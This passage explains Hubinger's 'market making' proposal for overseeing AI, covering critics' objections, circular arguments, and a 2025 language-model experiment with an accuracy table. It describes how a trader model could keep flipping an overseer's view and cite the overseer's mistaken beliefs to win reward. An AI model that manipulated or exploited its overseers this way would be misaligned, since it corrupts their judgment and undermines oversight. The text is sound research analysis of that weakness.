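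The process may also never settle. If every answer has some counterargument that would change the overseer's mind, the trader can always change it again. Suppose each new argument moves the overseer's estimate from 20% to 80% or back, and the market maker can't tell when the arguments will stop. Its best first prediction is then 50%, which reflects the overseer's indecision rather than the strength of the evidence.

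Hubinger and the commenter also disagreed about how hard a question the method can handle. An overseer who adds two numbers at a time needs 99 additions to check a sum of 100 numbers. In a debate, the overseer can halve the list at each step, following only the disputed half, and reach the error in about seven steps. Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the market maker's own answers for each half of the list. If those were right, the overseer would need only one addition. The commenter objected that outside arithmetic there may be no clear way to break a question into smaller ones, and two wrong answers could then support each other. For example, the trader might cite the market maker's answer that 2 + 5 = 8 to justify 8 − 5 = 2, and cite the market maker's answer that 8 − 5 = 2 to justify 2 + 5 = 8.

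In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran the exchange with language models but didn't train them. The same model played both roles for up to ten rounds. They compared the market maker's final answers with its first ones on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model family | Common misconceptions | Everyday dilemmas | Common sense | Ethics: intuitions | Ethics: justice |
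|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Despite the average gains, two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each got worse on four of the five sets. The arguments may not have caused the gains, because a model that reconsidered its answer ten times on its own might also have improved. Gho and colleagues treated the exchange as settled when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another, so an answer could count as settled while still moving between yes and no.

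More importantly, the experiment had no separate overseer. The market maker was revising its own opinion, whereas Hubinger's proposal depends on a model learning to predict someone else's. Gho and colleagues also assumed the trader argued in good faith and did not test dishonest traders. Holmes's earlier *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024) also left out the training step. The central hope, that training would make the first prediction match a well-informed final view, therefore has no experimental support yet.

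If no argument can correct an overseer's misconception, the market maker will learn to predict it. The trader then gets no reward for trying to correct the misconception, because the prediction doesn't move, but it can still gain reward by basing other arguments on the misconception. For example, if a fact-checker wrongly trusts a website, the trader has a reason to cite that website whenever it helps. The error then spreads to questions the overseer would otherwise have judged correctly.
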